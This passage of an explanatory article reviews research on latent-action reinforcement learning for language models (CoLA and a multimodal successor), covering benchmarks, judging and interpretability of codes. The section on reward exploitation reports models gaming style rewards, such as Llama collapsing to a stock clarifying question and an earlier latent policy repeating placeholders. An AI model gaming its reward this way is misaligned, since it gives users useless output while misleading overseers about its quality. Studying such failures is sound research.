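When Jia and colleagues fine-tuned the world model on mathematics with codes from the inverse dynamics model, it scored 25.0, well below plain Llama. They attributed the low score to overfitting, because these codes contain too much information about the next token. Using codes from the policy instead raised the score to 41.0.

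This is the same remedy as LaRL's lite ELBO, and it can make the codes less distinct in the same way. The word clouds appear to describe the model before fine-tuning, and Jia and colleagues did not report whether the codes kept their meanings afterwards.

### Less room to exploit the reward

The clearest benefit appeared when the reward was unreliable. Jia and colleagues trained both models to write in four styles (academic, business, entertainment and literary), using reward models that had learned each style from examples. Developers normally add a penalty to keep the trained model close to its starting point.

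With the penalty, GPT-4 preferred CoLA's responses to Llama's in 64.0% of comparisons. Without it, the figure was 96.1%, mainly because Llama's responses collapsed. When asked for the longest river in Africa, CoLA named the Nile, while the academic version of Llama replied that, as a researcher, it would like to clarify the question. That version of Llama gave nearly the same reply when asked for stress tips and when asked to translate a French sentence.

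When each model's responses without the penalty were compared with its own responses with it, CoLA's won 52.7% of comparisons and Llama's won 3.5%. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to the frozen world model. The policy can only pick tokens that the world model already ranks first under some code, which makes broken language harder to produce. This restriction could still allow a fluent but useless reply like Llama's stock question, which contains only ordinary words. TCUP's latent policy had already exploited a reward through a frozen decoder by repeating placeholders.

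### Images, characters and personal advice

*Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (Li, Lang and colleagues, 2026) applies CoLA's method to conversations about images. It uses Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and replaces the choice among 152,000 tokens with a choice among 128 codes.

The codes have to cover many kinds of conversation, but text paired with images is scarce. The team had 14 million images with about one billion tokens of text, while one text-only collection they used contains 627 billion tokens. Training directly on text alone could make the system neglect images, because the model's internal vectors for text differ from those for text with an image.

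Li and colleagues therefore trained a projector $P$ that takes the vector for a text and estimates the vector it would have with a suitable image. It first learns from real pairs. On text without images there is no correct answer to learn from, so a second projector $P'$ converts the estimate back, and training requires the round trip to end near its starting point:

$$P'(P(e))\approx e$$

where $e$ is the vector for the text. If $P$ lost the information that a text is about tennis, $P'$ could not restore it, and the error would be large.

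Removing the round-trip requirement lowered the average score from 0.893 to 0.870, and removing the text-only data lowered it to 0.865. Removing the projector altogether lowered it only to 0.880, so a projector trained only on the scarce pairs may be worse than having no projector.

They tested the system on two tasks. In MMRole, it comments on an image in the voice of a character, such as Rachel Green from the sitcom *Friends*. In PCogAlignBench, it advises a user whose roles in life it knows, such as a mother who works as a shop cashier and wants to use a ladder safely. The score is the average rating of the system's responses divided by the average rating of the reference responses, so a score of 1 would mean that both were rated equally good on average.

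Reinforcement learning used GRPO, which samples several responses to the same prompt, eight in this case, and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. These are the results:

| Test | 3B, tokens | 3B, codes | 7B, tokens | 7B, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMRole, familiar | 0.838 | 0.949 | 0.892 | 0.920 |
| MMRole, new | 0.796 | 0.915 | 0.840 | 0.872 |
| PCogAlignBench, first set | 0.845 | 0.871 | 0.870 | 0.898 |
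| PCogAlignBench, second set | 0.845 | 0.837 | 0.851 | 0.852 |
| Average | 0.831 | 0.893 | 0.863 | 0.885 |

The codes helped most with role-play and in the smaller model. They did not help on the second set of PCogAlignBench, which contains user roles outside the training set. The average gain was similar with three other reinforcement learning algorithms. Further training on the same extra texts without codes did not help, so the gain comes from the codes or the way they are trained, rather than from the extra data alone.

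A language model, Qwen3-235B, gave all the ratings and also supplied the training rewards, using the same instructions. Both kinds of training had this advantage, so the comparison between them is fair in that respect, but a higher score for the codes may partly reflect a better fit to this model's ratings. Earlier studies had found that ratings made with these instructions agree well with human judgement, but the responses in those studies had not been trained to satisfy the instructions. Li and colleagues did not have people rate their responses.

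### More varied responses

Li and colleagues attribute the gain to better exploration. GRPO has little to compare if all eight sampled responses are nearly the same. They measured variety as the reciprocal of the average similarity between responses to the same prompt. On MMRole, variety was 1.079 for tokens and 1.248 for codes (average similarities of 0.93 and 0.80). On PCogAlignBench, the average similarity was 0.96 for tokens and 0.84 for codes.

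In one published example, Rachel Green comments on a photograph of a tennis player. All four token-level responses open like an essay, recalling countless hours on a tennis court. The four code-level responses begin with "Oh my God", which suits the character far better, and then differ from one another.

The varied responses were not always sensible. One of the code-level responses about the ladder recommends placing its foot five feet from the wall for every three feet of ladder, which is impossible. The judge rated PCogAlignBench responses on five aspects, including conversational flow and sensitivity to the user's role, but not factual accuracy.

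Sampling responses took 1.13 times as long because of the extra step of choosing a code, but updating the policy took 0.86 times as long. Overall, training took 1.08 times as long.

### Two hundred codes for one response

Responses in these two tasks average about 200 tokens, so each one takes about 200 codes. The number of decisions is the same as in token-level training, and only the number of options at each decision falls:

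| | Decisions per response | Options per decision | Possible sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tokens | 200 | 152,000 | about $10^{1036}$ |
| One code per token | 200 | 128 | about $10^{421}$ |
| One code per response | 1 | 128 | 128 |

Leaving out some refinements, the update for a single response is

$$A\sum_{t=1}^{200}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z_t|x_{1:t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $A$ measures how far the response's score lies above or below its group's average. Token-level training has the same formula with the token $x_{t+1}$ in place of $z_t$. If the judge liked only the last sentence, the codes behind the first sentence would get the same credit. LaRL shortened the sum, while CoLA and its successor keep its length and make each term a choice among fewer options.

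The difference is greater for someone trying to interpret the codes. A single code in LIDM could stand for a question about the area, whereas a token-level system uses about six codes for "Do you need free parking?", and none of them stands for the question. "You do need free parking." uses nearly the same words to make a statement.

A log of these codes would also add little to a log of the text. An operator could in principle inspect an utterance-level code and stop the reply before the system writes anything, whereas a token-level code is available only one token ahead.

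The intervention test used for utterance-level codes has no direct equivalent for token-level codes. Setting all 200 positions to code 8 would probably produce nonsense. Setting code 8 at one position changes one token, after which the policy chooses the rest. That token can influence the rest of the reply, since a reply that begins with "Do" is more likely to become a question than one that begins with "There". But an operator could get the same effect more simply by forcing the first word.

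### Control by an optimiser and control by a person

Both papers have "controlling" in their titles, and in one sense the results justify the word. Reinforcement learning can steer the model through the codes, as the higher scores and the four trained styles show. This doesn't require labels for the codes, because the optimiser only has to learn which codes tend to precede a good score.

CoLA has no labelled code that a person can set to make the next reply a question. The practical option is to write a reward for questions and train a new policy, much as Saleh and colleagues did for their chatbots. Each behaviour needs its own training run, but these runs take fewer computing resources with CoLA, because reinforcement learning changes only a policy of about 2 billion parameters and several policies could share one world model.

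Li and colleagues write that their latent actions "lack interpretability" and that it remains unclear which concepts the codes capture or how they relate to behaviour that people would recognise. They left the question to future work. Codebooks of 64, 128 and 256 codes scored 0.896, 0.893 and 0.897, so an analyst could make that work easier by studying the smallest codebook without giving up performance.

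Robotics researchers have already tried a suitable test, swapping latent actions and checking how the predictions change. In *LAPT-Scale* (2026), they inferred a latent action from one video of hands at work and used it in the prediction for another. In three examples, the predicted hand movement became more like that in the first video, while the scene stayed mostly the same. *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026) reports that swapping latent actions while keeping the robot's current view fixed led to wrong predictions, so the model depends on them.

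For conversation, one could take the codes inferred from a question about parking and insert them into a conversation about restaurants. If this usually produced a question that suited a restaurant, the sequence of codes would carry something like a dialogue act, but if it produced a jumble, the codes would be little more than word choices tied to their original text. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have done this with a conversational model.

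Such a test is necessary even if someone learns to read the codes. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined internal activity that could be used to predict an agent's next action with high accuracy. Pushing that activity in the direction associated with a chosen action produced the action in 3.6% of cases, no better than a random push. Replacing the activity across all twelve tokens before the decision with activity from another case worked in 20.8% of cases. Changing what a reply does may likewise require an edit that spans many tokens.

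A latent action could also last longer than one token. In experiments by Kobayashi and colleagues, a latent action could last for many steps before the next one replaced it. In a conversation, a latent action that lasted for a sentence could represent a question or an offer, and a 200-token reply might need only ten latent actions.
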